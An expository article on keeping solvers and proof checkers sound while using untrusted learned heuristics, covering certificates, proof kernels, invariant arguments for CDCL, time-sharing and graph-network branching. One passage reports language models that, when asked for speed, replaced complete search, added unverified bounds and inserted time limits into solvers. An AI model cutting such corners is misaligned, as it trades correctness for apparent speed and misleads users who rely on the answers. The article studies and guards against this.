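# Using untrusted learned heuristics inside sound solvers and proof checkers

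## Background: searching for an answer and checking it

Many problems in mathematics and computing have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A solver is a program that searches for answers to one precisely defined class of problems. For example, SAT (short for satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether any values of a formula's true/false variables make the formula true, and a SAT solver searches for such values. A proof assistant lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step. A user of the proof assistant Lean can state that no fraction squares to 2, write a proof, and see which line fails if the proof has an error.

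Solvers and programs that search for proofs have far more possibilities than they can try, so they rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to try next, such as "start with the variable that appears in the most places". For decades programmers wrote these rules by hand. A learned heuristic is a trained model, or code that a model wrote, that guides a search or proposes an answer with no guarantee of being right, even if it is right nearly every time. It might be a neural network that ranks the variables of a formula, or a language model that writes a whole proof.

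Whether a heuristic's mistakes matter depends on two properties of the procedure that uses it. A procedure is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct, so a sound SAT solver never reports "no solution" for a formula that has one. It is complete if it eventually gives a definite answer on every input in its scope. A program that tries every possible assignment in order is complete, but one that guesses assignments at random is not, because it never stops guessing when the formula has no solution. A procedure can be sound without being complete, as is a program that only prints "don't know". Losing soundness is more dangerous than losing completeness, because users notice a missing answer but usually can't detect a wrong one.

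### Why checking costs less than finding

Take a formula with two variables and two clauses, where a clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

(x or y) and (not x or y)

Setting x to false and y to true makes the formula true, since y satisfies both clauses. Anyone can check this by substitution, and the work grows only with the length of the formula. The check is the same whether the assignment came from a careful algorithm, a neural network or coin flips.

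If we add a third clause, "not y", no assignment works, so there is nothing to check by substitution. We can establish this by trying all four combinations of values, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. We can also give a proof. If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, and if x is true, the second clause does. So y must be true, which contradicts the third clause. This proof takes two steps, and a program that implements the one inference rule it uses can check both without searching.

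The assignment and the two-step argument are both certificates, which are data that a program supplies with its answer so that a separate program can confirm it. This second program, called the checker, accepts or rejects the certificate. The certificate for "yes, there is a solution" is short and obvious, but the certificate for "no solution exists" is a proof, which somebody has to construct and which can be very long.

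The gap between searching for an answer and checking it is even wider in mathematics generally. No program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, but a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk identify this ability to check proofs as the basis of all computer proof systems.

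*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest general account of certificates. Its opening example uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program prints yes or no. A certifying program prints the colouring if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it prints a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which the colours cannot alternate. A theorem guarantees that every graph without a colouring contains such a loop, but the user does not need to know the theorem, only to see that an odd loop rules out a colouring.

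In an older example from arithmetic, a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3 and supplies 3 and −2 as a certificate, because 3 × 15 − 2 × 21 = 3. The checker confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 21 and 15 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

In general terms, write x for the input, y for the output and w for the certificate, which McConnell and colleagues call a witness. Let φ(x) mean that the input is legitimate, ψ(x, y) that y is a correct output for x, and W(x, y, w) that the checker accepts. The essential requirement is

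φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y).

McConnell and colleagues also require, informally, that W be trivial to evaluate and that the implication have a simple proof. The formula doesn't refer to how the program arrived at y and w. They had human programmers' bugs in mind, but they point out that the scheme also covers algorithms that are themselves incorrect. It likewise covers a trained model whose inner workings nobody understands.

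The condition φ(x) is easy to overlook. For binary search, it requires the list to be sorted. The search can then certify that a number is absent by returning two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. If the list is not sorted, this certificate still passes the check, but the number may be in the list. Checking that the whole list is sorted would take far longer than the search, so the checker assumes it is.

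A rejection doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or only its certificate, so the user discards both. Mistakes by the untrusted part therefore waste time and lose answers, but the answers that pass the check are correct.

### Two protections, and what remains to trust

There are two ways to use a learned heuristic without giving up soundness. The first is to use it only at choice points, which are steps where an algorithm can take any of several options and remain sound. For example, a heuristic can choose which variable a SAT solver tries first, because a poor choice lengthens the search but doesn't change the answer. The second is to let the model produce any output, including a finished answer, but accept that output only after a checker has verified a certificate for it.

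The two protections differ in what the user must trust. Confining the model to choice points still leaves the user relying on the whole solver, often a large, heavily optimised program with its own bugs. With a certificate, the user has to trust only the checker, not the solver.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be true. For a SAT certificate, it includes the checker, the compiler that translated the checker into machine code, and the processor. Processors can have faults. One version of Intel's Pentium chip, for example, divided some numbers wrongly because a lookup table was incomplete. The trusted base also includes the problem statement. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considers this the most important remaining worry, since a flawless proof of a badly formulated theorem means nothing. Paulson thinks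 the danger is greater in work on real systems than in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already, and singles out computer security, where authors have often set up their models to favour the result they wanted.

### Small kernels, checked programs and certifying algorithms

These ideas predate their use in machine learning. The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath in 1968, and Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first working theorem prover. It had no automation, so users supplied every detail of a proof. De Bruijn also gave the standard reply to the objection that a proof-checking program may itself be faulty. Although a proof can run to megabytes, the program only has to check whether each step obeys one of a small number of logical rules, so it can be short enough for a logician to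 read. Barendregt and Wiedijk named the resulting standard the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets it if a small independent program can check its proofs, so that sceptics can write their own checker.

Storing whole proofs took a lot of memory, however. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF, a proof checker of 1972, kept each proof in memory on a machine that, according to Paulson, could address little more than a megabyte. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and designed a successor that stored only the theorems. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner made "theorem" a data type whose starting values were the axioms and whose only operations were the rules of inference. The programming language's type checker rejected any program that tried to make a theorem in another way. Users could therefore write proof-search procedures as elaborate as they liked. A faulty procedure might fail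 to reach a theorem, but any theorem it did produce would follow from the axioms by the rules of inference.

The kernel of a proof assistant is the small part that every proof must pass. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) explain in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that the popular system Isabelle still rests on Milner's design. The drawback is that no certificate leaves the system, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel itself. Lean has a small kernel and also lets users export proofs for independent checking, as its chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes in the talk *Lean*.

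A small kernel can still be wrong. HOL, a descendant of LCF, had rules for introducing new definitions that seemed "obviously correct" to its builders, but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found that they were not. The rules mishandled statements whose truth depends on the type of object they are about. For example, "all objects of this type are equal" is true for a type with one member and false for a type with two. A user could give such a statement a name that did not mention the type, then prove the named statement both true and false, and anything follows from that contradiction. Gordon reports that extra conditions on the rules easily fixed the problem, and that Andrew Pitts then proved on paper that the repaired rules were safe. The kernel was small enough for people to find the fault, understand it and fix it.

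The same concern led to work outside logic on checking ordinary programs. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) deals with programs that supply no certificate. Its checker may use random numbers and may run the program being checked on further inputs it selects. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability. If its answer on the given input is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. McConnell and colleagues object that such a checker can itself be a complicated program that everyone then assumes to be correct.

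Proof-carrying code applies certificates to untrusted software. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) aimed to let an operating system run untrusted code at full speed inside its kernel, which here means the core of the operating system, not of a proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the procedure in more detail. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver then derives from the code the statement to be proved, checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that statement, and runs the program without further checks. Because the receiver derives the statement, the supplier cannot substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the code or the proof and the check still succeeds, the resulting code is also safe. The receiver has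 to trust the policy and a short validation program.

Certifying algorithms grew out of a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the test had wrongly rejected, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the program had a bug that took days to find. From then on, the program had to justify a "no" by showing one of two small forbidden patterns inside the graph. For a "yes", it lists the order of the lines around each point, and the checker counts the regions that this order produces. For a connected graph with n points, m lines and f regions, the order gives a drawing without crossings exactly when n + f = m + 2, as with 8 points, 11 lines and 5 regions.

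The first certifying version took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, making it much slower than the faulty program. A version as fast as the faulty program came only later. According to Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, which share their title with the 2010 survey, the idea became a design principle for the whole library in 1995, and the name "certifying algorithm" dates from 2003. By 2010 there were more than a hundred such algorithms, according to the survey.

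### Proofs too long to read

For most of this history a patient person could have read what the machine was checking, but in 2026 that stopped being true of some of the most important results. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model itself turned each argument into a Lean certificate. In October the company released 722 papers at once. About 45% came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof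 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. The Lean community certified it the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. No referee will read that, so belief in the result depends on the checker and everything it relies on.

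Some mathematicians and computer scientists dislike this arrangement on principle. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton return to an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticise and use it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this process needs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but concedes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. These objections are weak grounds for doubting a checked theorem, because a proof can be correct and still be useless to its readers. They are stronger as a reminder that readers used to catch errors. Paulson, who has spent a career building proof assistants, still wants formal proofs that people can follow, partly because a knowledgeable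 reader may discover a wrong definition when the steps of a legible proof don't go as expected.

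## Which decisions can be left to a learned component

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values for variables, works out what follows, and undoes guesses that contradict the formula. These guesses are choice points. The proof that they cannot affect soundness is short and also covers many other solvers and provers.

### Why any chooser gives correct answers

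A procedure moves through a series of states, where a state records everything the procedure has worked out so far. In each state the rules allow one or more legal steps. The chooser is whatever picks among them: a hand-written rule, a neural network, a coin. Suppose that some property of states, known as an invariant, meets three conditions:

1. The starting state has the property.
2. If a state has the property, so does every state that one legal step can reach from it.
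3. If the procedure gives a definite answer in a state with the property, that answer is correct.

Then every definite answer is correct. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The property holds after zero steps by condition 1. If it holds after n steps, it still holds after n + 1 by condition 2, whichever legal step the chooser picks. So it holds in every state the procedure reaches, including the one in which it gives a definite answer, and that answer is correct by condition 3. The proof does not depend on how the chooser picks, so the chooser may inspect the whole state, remember earlier runs, or come from somebody who wants the solver to fail.

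Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, worked this out for SAT solvers. Their state consists of the values assigned so far, with a mark on each guess, and the current list of clauses. Six rules change it:

- Decide guesses a value for an unassigned variable.
- UnitPropagate looks for a clause in which all alternatives but one are false, and makes the last one true.
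- Backjump applies when a clause has become false. It undoes one or more guesses and adds a value that follows from those that remain.
- Fail answers "unsatisfiable" when a clause is false and there are no guesses left to undo.
- Learn adds a clause that follows from the current ones.
- Forget removes a clause that follows from the rest.

The two main parts of the invariant are that the current clauses are logically equivalent to the original formula, and that every value that is not a guess follows from the original formula and the guesses made before it. Both are true at the start, when no variable has a value. Learn and Forget preserve the equivalence because they add and remove only clauses that follow from the other clauses. UnitPropagate and Backjump add only values that follow from the formula and earlier guesses, and Decide adds only a guess. When Fail applies, there are no guesses,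 so all the assigned values follow from the formula alone. Since these values make a clause false, the formula has no solution. If every variable has a value and no clause is false, the values satisfy the current clauses and therefore the original formula.

For the unsatisfiable formula from the background section, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y), a poor choice adds two steps but does not change the answer. A good chooser starts with the third clause, which makes y false. The first clause then makes x true, the second clause is false, and Fail applies at the third step. A poor chooser starts by guessing that x is true. The second clause then makes y true, which contradicts the third, so the solver backtracks and sets x to false. The first clause then makes y true, the third is false again, and Fail applies at the fifth step.

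Dijkstra and Ahrens (2026), in *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq*, give a computer-checked version for a simpler set of rules, without learning or restarts. They define a strategy as a function that takes a state and either returns a later state or stops. It must stop after Fail, it may stop elsewhere only if no basic rule applies, and each move must consist of one or more legal steps. They prove that every such function yields a solver that finishes with the correct answer. A programmer can meet these conditions with any model by using it only to rank the legal steps. However, the function's only input is the current state, so a heuristic that stores its own data during the search needs an extension, which they leave to future work. Their solver is a proof of concept, and the largest formula it handled had 155 variables. *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget,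 Restart, and Incrementality* covers the fuller set of rules in Isabelle.

### Four uses of a model

**Ordering or selecting among legal steps.** The proof covers this case directly. Vampire, a prover for first-order logic, negates the statement it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction. It keeps a set of waiting clauses and a set of active ones. In each round it activates one waiting clause, draws every conclusion that combines it with active clauses, and adds the conclusions to the waiting set. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) trained a neural network to score the waiting clauses. With the network and about ten seconds per problem, Vampire solved 20% more problems unseen in training than it did with the default strategy, from which the network had first learned. A bad score only delays a useful clause, because the inference rules produce the same conclusions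 from a clause whenever it is activated.

The surrounding program must ensure that the model's choice is legal. For example, the SAT solver CaDiCaL lets outside code suggest the next guess. If the suggested variable already has a value, the solver ignores the suggestion and uses its own heuristic (Fazekas, Niemetz and colleagues, 2024, *Satisfiability Modulo User Propagators*).

**Setting a parameter of a bound that is valid for every value.** Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, at least one of them must be 1, and we want to make 3x + 2y as small as possible. For any number u ≥ 0, adding u(1 − x − y) to the cost can't raise it for a permitted choice, since 1 − x − y is then zero or negative. The smallest value of the altered cost over all four combinations, permitted or not, is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum:

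u + min(0, 3 − u) + min(0, 2 − u).

With u = 2 the bound is 2, which is the true minimum. With u = 1 it is 1, and with u = 10 it is −5, which is true but useless. A model can propose any u, provided that the program replaces negative values of u with zero. If a model instead predicts the bound itself, say in integer programming, the bound may be false.

A learned model can propose a candidate that a checker then tests, such as a full assignment for a formula. In the terms of the proof, "report this assignment" becomes a legal step only after substitution has shown that the assignment satisfies every clause. Such checks are also useful for constraint solvers, which handle a wider range of conditions than SAT solvers. *SUNNY-CP and the MiniZinc Challenge* (2017) reports that a third of the solvers in the 2014 MiniZinc Challenge gave at least one wrong answer. In the 2015 challenge, the program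 sunny-cp, which runs several solvers on each problem, checked the solutions of a solver whose own author had called it unreliable. The check caught 21 wrong answers. Without it, one version of sunny-cp would have won no medal instead of gold.

**Discarding cases, declaring answers or stopping early.** A search that splits a problem into cases relies on the invariant that every solution lies in a case still open. If a model deletes a case because it looks hopeless, that case may contain a solution, and "no solution" then applies only to the cases the program kept. To prevent this error, the program can return "unknown" whenever it has deleted a case without proof, require a proof that the deleted case is empty, or move the case to the back of the queue instead of deleting it. With the last option, the model decides only the order in which cases are searched.

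Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured how often language models make such unsafe decisions. They had three models write solvers for 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances in total, using one prompt that asked only for correctness and another that also asked for speed. The median speed-up was between 1.03 and 1.12 times. When asked for speed, the models replaced complete search with an incomplete method in 16% of the plain Python solvers, and added unverified "tight" bounds to 13.5% of the solvers built on Google's OR-Tools library. GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were typically true, and its accuracy on the problems where it added them rose by 2.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2's bounds were more often wrong, and its accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Better models will presumably write better bounds, but a solver can't guarantee correct answers if it relies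 on bounds that are only usually true.

Wang and colleagues also had to forbid the models to write time limits into the solvers, which the models otherwise did often. A time limit is harmless if the program returns "unknown" when time runs out, but the answer can be wrong if the program instead presents its best solution so far as the optimum, or reports that no solution exists because it hasn't found one.

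### Dropping and adding clauses

An unsafe decision often makes only one of a solver's two answers, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", unreliable. Suppose a model chooses which clauses a SAT solver deletes to save memory, and it picks an original clause that does not follow from the rest. Deleting that clause breaks the Forget rule and leaves the solver with a weaker formula, which may be satisfiable even if the original is not.

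Dropping a clause from a formula leaves a reduced formula that every solution of the full formula still satisfies. If the solver proves that the reduced formula has no solution, the full formula has none either, so "unsatisfiable" stays correct. But a solution of the reduced formula may violate the dropped clause. For example, if we drop "not y" from the three-clause formula above, the solver can return x false and y true, which violates that clause. The program must therefore check every solution the solver returns against the full formula. A solution that passes is correct; otherwise, the program restores the violated clause and continues.

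Solvers for SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) use this pattern on purpose. Their formulas contain statements such as "b = c" that a SAT solver can't interpret. In the "lazy" method that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe, the SAT solver first treats each statement as a bare true/false variable, which leaves out all the laws of equality and arithmetic. An "unsatisfiable" answer is final. A "satisfiable" answer goes to a second program that applies the laws, and if the statements contradict each other, that program returns a new clause to rule out the combination. The solver must keep these clauses, or it could propose the same bad assignment forever.

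If a learned component adds a clause that does not follow from the formula, a "satisfiable" answer stays correct, because any assignment that satisfies the larger formula also satisfies the original, but an "unsatisfiable" answer becomes unreliable. CaDiCaL's interface lets outside code suggest guesses, which is harmless, but it also lets that code add clauses. According to Fazekas and colleagues, the solver by default records these clauses as part of the original problem when it writes a proof. A false clause could therefore lead to a valid proof about the wrong formula. Deleting a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so common SAT proof checkers do not verify deletions.

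Fixing a variable to a predicted value is a special case of adding a clause. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability* (Attias, Gao and Reyzin, 2025) shows that knowing the correct values of a random fraction of the variables speeds up some of the algorithms with the best known worst-case running times. But if the predicted values may be wrong, failing to find a solution with them fixed does not prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

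### Termination, completeness, time and memory

The invariance argument does not show that the procedure finishes. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2020) gives the example of versat, a SAT solver whose builders proved that its "unsatisfiable" answers are correct but did not prove termination. A hostile chooser that follows the six rules above can keep a solver running forever by repeatedly learning and forgetting the same clause. Solvers also have a Restart rule, which clears the assigned values but keeps the learned clauses. A chooser that restarts after every guess makes no progress either.

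Nieuwenhuis and colleagues show that two conditions are enough to guarantee that the search finishes. The run must not contain an endless stretch of only Learn and Forget steps, and the number of other steps between restarts must keep growing. Between restarts, those other steps never return to an earlier assignment, and a formula allows only finitely many assignments, so the growing intervals eventually become long enough for the search to finish.

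First-order provers need a different condition, because they can generate infinitely many clauses. Suppose the input contains P(0), the rule "if P(n) then P(n+1)", and the contradictory pair Q and not Q. A chooser that always picks the newest clause about P derives P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on, and never reaches the contradiction. The prover still reports nothing false, but it is no longer complete. To prevent this, clause selection must be fair, meaning that no clause waits forever (*ProofWatch*, 2018).

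A prover can easily guarantee fairness by taking the oldest waiting clause at every k-th pick and letting the model make the other picks. New clauses join behind the old ones, so a clause with m older clauses ahead of it is selected within k(m + 1) picks, whatever the model does. The prover E already alternated between criteria in this way, such as the oldest clause and the shortest, before *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017) added a neural network as another criterion. Suda instead used a single queue ordered by the network. Such a queue is fair only if its scores eventually bring every clause to the front, though few users would notice the difference with a limit of ten seconds per problem.

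In practice, running time is the more serious weakness. Fazekas and colleagues warn that overriding a SAT solver's own guesses carries a high risk of ruining its performance. The model also takes time to run. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) reports that the first researchers to put modern neural networks into E found them too slow to simply replace its usual clause selection. When the prompt asked for speed, the plain Python and Python-with-OR-Tools solvers in Wang and colleagues' experiments ran slower on between 40% and 63% of the instances solved both with and without that request. A model that never lets the solver forget a learned clause can also fill the machine's memory. The solver then crashes without an answer, which preserves soundness but doesn't help the user.

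### Sharing time with a default solver

A user can limit the loss of time by running the guided solver and an ordinary one in alternation and taking whichever answer comes first. Let the guided solver get a share a of the processor's time, with a between 0 and 1, and let the default solver get the remaining 1 − a. Write T_guided and T_default for the times that each would need alone. After t seconds the guided solver has run for a·t seconds, so it finishes when a·t = T_guided, which is at t = T_guided/a. By the same reasoning the default solver finishes at t = T_default/(1 − a). Apart from the cost of switching between them,

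total time ≤ min( T_guided/a, T_default/(1 − a) ).

The bound holds even if the guided solver never finishes, in which case T_guided is infinite. Suppose the default solver needs 100 seconds alone:

| Share for the guided solver | Total if it needs 10 s alone | Total if it never finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 s | 125 s |
| 50% | 20 s | 200 s |
| 80% | 12.5 s | 500 s |

Time-sharing between the guided and default solvers beats running the default alone only if T_guided is less than a × T_default, where a is the guided solver's share of the time. Small speedups therefore don't justify it. Wang and colleagues measured a guided solver that was at most 1.12 times as fast, and even at that speed a would have to exceed 89%. If the guided solver then failed, the run would take more than nine times as long as the default alone. Time-sharing makes sense when the model sometimes makes the solver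 ten times as fast and sometimes fails completely.

Both solvers must be sound, or have their answers checked, because the user accepts whichever answer arrives first. Checking a proposed solution is quick. But *SUNNY-CP and the MiniZinc Challenge* points out that constraint solvers usually give no proof when they report that no solution exists, so checking that report means solving the problem again.

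The same trade-off appears in the theory of algorithms with predictions, which studies how to use advice that may be wrong. Researchers divide an algorithm's cost by the lowest cost possible with hindsight. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) calls the worst ratio under perfect predictions the algorithm's consistency, and the worst ratio under any predictions its robustness. In its simplest example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season and keeps renting may pay 10,000 over 10,000 days, when buying would have cost 100. Always following the forecast has perfect consistency but no robustness. If the skier instead buys on day 50 after a forecast of at least 100 days, and on day 200 after a shorter one, the cost is at most 1.5 times the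 lowest possible when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong.

For scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine, Kumar and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as the one for solvers. They run a scheduler that relies on the predictions at rate λ and one that ignores them at rate 1 − λ. If the two have ratios α and β on their own, the combination achieves the smaller of α/λ and β/(1 − λ). They must also assume that shortening some jobs never makes either scheduler's result worse, because both schedulers work on the same jobs. The bound for two solvers racing to find one answer doesn't require this assumption.

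For solvers, it is natural to compare the total time with the guided solver's time when the advice is good and with the default solver's time when it is bad. To keep the total within 1 + ε times the guided solver's time, we must set a = 1/(1 + ε), which makes the worst case 1 + 1/ε times the default solver's time. With ε = 0.25, this gives the 80% share and the worst case of 500 seconds in the table. A cleverer scheme might do better, but for some problems no scheme can do much better. One is online search, for which *A Regression Approach to Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2022) proves that any algorithm with consistency 1 + ε must have robustness of at least the order of 1/ε.

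### Keeping the model away from the solver's memory

All of these guarantees assume that the heuristic only returns a choice. It can safely read the solver's state but not write to it. If it is C++ code compiled into the solver, a stray memory write can change a clause or an assigned value, bypassing the solver's legal steps. It is safer to run the heuristic as a separate process that returns a number, have the solver check that the number refers to a legal option, and set separate memory limits so that the heuristic cannot also stop the default solver by running out of memory. The same concern arises for proofs that run code inside Lean.

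When a language model rewrites the solver itself, the learned component cannot be kept separate from the code that must be sound. AutoModSAT, the system in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), works this way, so it relies on checking the solver's answers. A separate program substitutes each satisfying assignment the solver returns into the original formula, and every "unsatisfiable" answer must come with a proof that an independent checker accepts. If either check fails, AutoModSAT rejects that version of the solver.

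## Learned branching in SAT solvers

A SAT solver can safely take its guesses from any source as long as every clause it adds follows from the formula. Each time a CDCL solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it derives a new clause, and the derivation is valid whatever the guesses were.

### How the solver learns from a contradiction

A CDCL solver applies the rules from the previous section in a loop, with occasional restarts. It guesses a value and propagates the consequences. If a clause becomes false while there are still guesses to undo, it takes three steps:

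1. Analyse the conflict: find the clauses that forced the values in the false clause and combine them into a new clause.
2. Learn: add the new clause to the formula.
3. Jump back: undo guesses until the new clause forces a value, then propagate again.

The analysis in step 1 combines clauses by a rule called resolution. From (A or v) and (B or not v), where A and B stand for the rest of each clause, it derives (A or B). This is valid because A must hold if v is false, and B must hold if v is true. The guesses influence which clauses the solver combines, but they are not premises of the rule. Each learned clause therefore follows from the original clauses and those learned before it, so by induction they all follow from the original formula. A solver can also write these clauses to a file as a proof for a separate checker, which the next section covers.

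Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or z) and (not x or not z)

and suppose the solver first guesses that x is true. The third clause forces z to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. Resolving these two clauses on z gives "not x". The solver learns this clause, undoes its guess and sets x to false. The first clause then forces y to be true, the second clause is false, and there is no guess left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Starting with y or z gives the same answer:

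| First guess | Forced values | Clause that becomes false | Learned clause | After jumping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true | z true | not x or not z | not x | x false and y true violate "x or not y" |
| y true | x true, z true | not x or not z | not x | x false and y true violate "x or not y" |
| z true | x false, y true | x or not y | x | x true and z true violate "not x or not z" |

Guessing "false" first also takes one guess and one learned clause. The solver learns "x" in some runs and "not x" in others, and both follow from the formula. The first two clauses imply x and the last two imply not x, so the formula has no solution.

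If the formula also has 20 irrelevant variables that appear only in the clause (w1 or w2 or … or w20), a poor branching heuristic might guess that all 20 are true before it guesses x. Guessing x then produces the same conflict and the same learned clause, "not x". Because this clause contains none of the new variables, the solver undoes all 21 guesses at once and finishes as before, so the bad order adds 20 decisions. A solver that learned no clauses and only reversed its latest guess would repeat the refutation for every combination of the new variables that satisfies their clause, more than a million times. On harder formulas, a bad order can also lead to many more conflicts.

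### Where a model can act

*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) lists the main heuristic decisions in CDCL: which variable to guess next, which value (polarity) to give it, which learned clauses to delete and when, and when to restart. All of these are choice points, provided the solver deletes only clauses that follow from the rest. CryptoMiniSat, for example, uses a small trained decision tree to choose which learned clauses to delete, but most research is on branching, the choice of variable and value.

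The usual hand-written rule for choosing a variable, VSIDS, gives each variable an activity score and guesses the variable with the highest. In the version that Selsam and Bjørner describe, the score of x after t conflicts is

the sum of ρ^(t − i) over every conflict i that involved x.

The constant ρ is below 1, so recent conflicts count most. The solver MiniSat sets ρ to 0.95, so a conflict from 100 conflicts ago counts less than 1% as much as the latest one.

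This rule takes very little time to run. *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) found that MiniSat spends 88.9% of its time on propagation, 9.2% on analysing conflicts and only 1.9% on branching. To save much time, a model therefore has to make choices that reduce propagation, and the saving must exceed the model's own running time.

### Turning a formula into a graph

Most of these models are graph neural networks, which take a set of linked nodes as input. A common encoding has one node for each literal, which is a variable or its negation, and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and a second kind joins each literal to its opposite. The four-clause formula above gives six literal nodes, four clause nodes, eight edges between literals and clauses, and three edges between opposites.

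Each node holds a list of numbers, which the network updates in rounds. In each round, every clause node first combines its numbers with those of its literals, and then every literal node combines its numbers with those of its clauses and its negation. After several rounds, a final step turns each node's numbers into a score. Because the network applies the same small functions at every node, one trained model can handle formulas of any size that fits in memory. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses does not change the scores.

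Two later variations make the graph more compact or better connected. Graph-Q-SAT uses one node per variable and labels each edge to show whether the variable is negated. NeuroBack adds a node to each connected part of the graph and links it to all the clauses there, so information can travel between any two variables in that part in at most four steps.

Such a network can't distinguish nodes whose positions in the graph match exactly. In the four-clause formula, if all literals start with the same numbers, x and not x must receive the same score. The literals y, not y, z and not z must also share a score. The network can learn to rank x above y and z, but not to rank "x is true" above "x is false". Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) name this in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* as one of the obstacles to using graph networks on large, structured formulas.

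### Predicting the answer instead of guiding the search

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, an early graph network that predicted directly whether a formula was satisfiable. Its training data were pairs of random formulas from a generator called SR, with each formula labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The generator adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable copy.

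NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Because the generator produces equal numbers of each, these rates imply that about 22% of NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" answers were wrong. Selsam and colleagues could extract a full solution from the network's internal values for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, and anyone can check such a solution by substitution. NeuroSAT provides no comparable way to check an "unsatisfiable" answer, so the procedure is not sound.

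*GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) combines CDCL with a search for promising variable values on a graphics processor, and adds the most confident values to the formula as new clauses. Fixing predicted values this way needs more care than ordinary guidance, because an "unsatisfiable" answer then doesn't show that the original formula is unsatisfiable. To prove unsatisfiability, GaloisSAT uses a different mode, which picks d variables and solves the formula once for each of their 2^d combinations of values. On formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition, Kim and colleagues report speedups of 8.41 times for satisfiable formulas and 1.29 times for unsatisfiable ones, but they sorted the formulas into these two groups beforehand. A user who doesn't know the answer would have to run both modes side by side.

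### Guidance systems before 2025

NeuroCore, the system in Selsam and Bjørner's paper, predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that has no solution by itself. In the example with 20 irrelevant variables, the core is the original four clauses, so a good prediction favours x, y and z. In the MiniSat version, NeuroCore's predictions replaced all the activity scores every 100 seconds, and the solver otherwise ran as usual. MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition within 5,000 seconds each with NeuroCore, and 187 without it.

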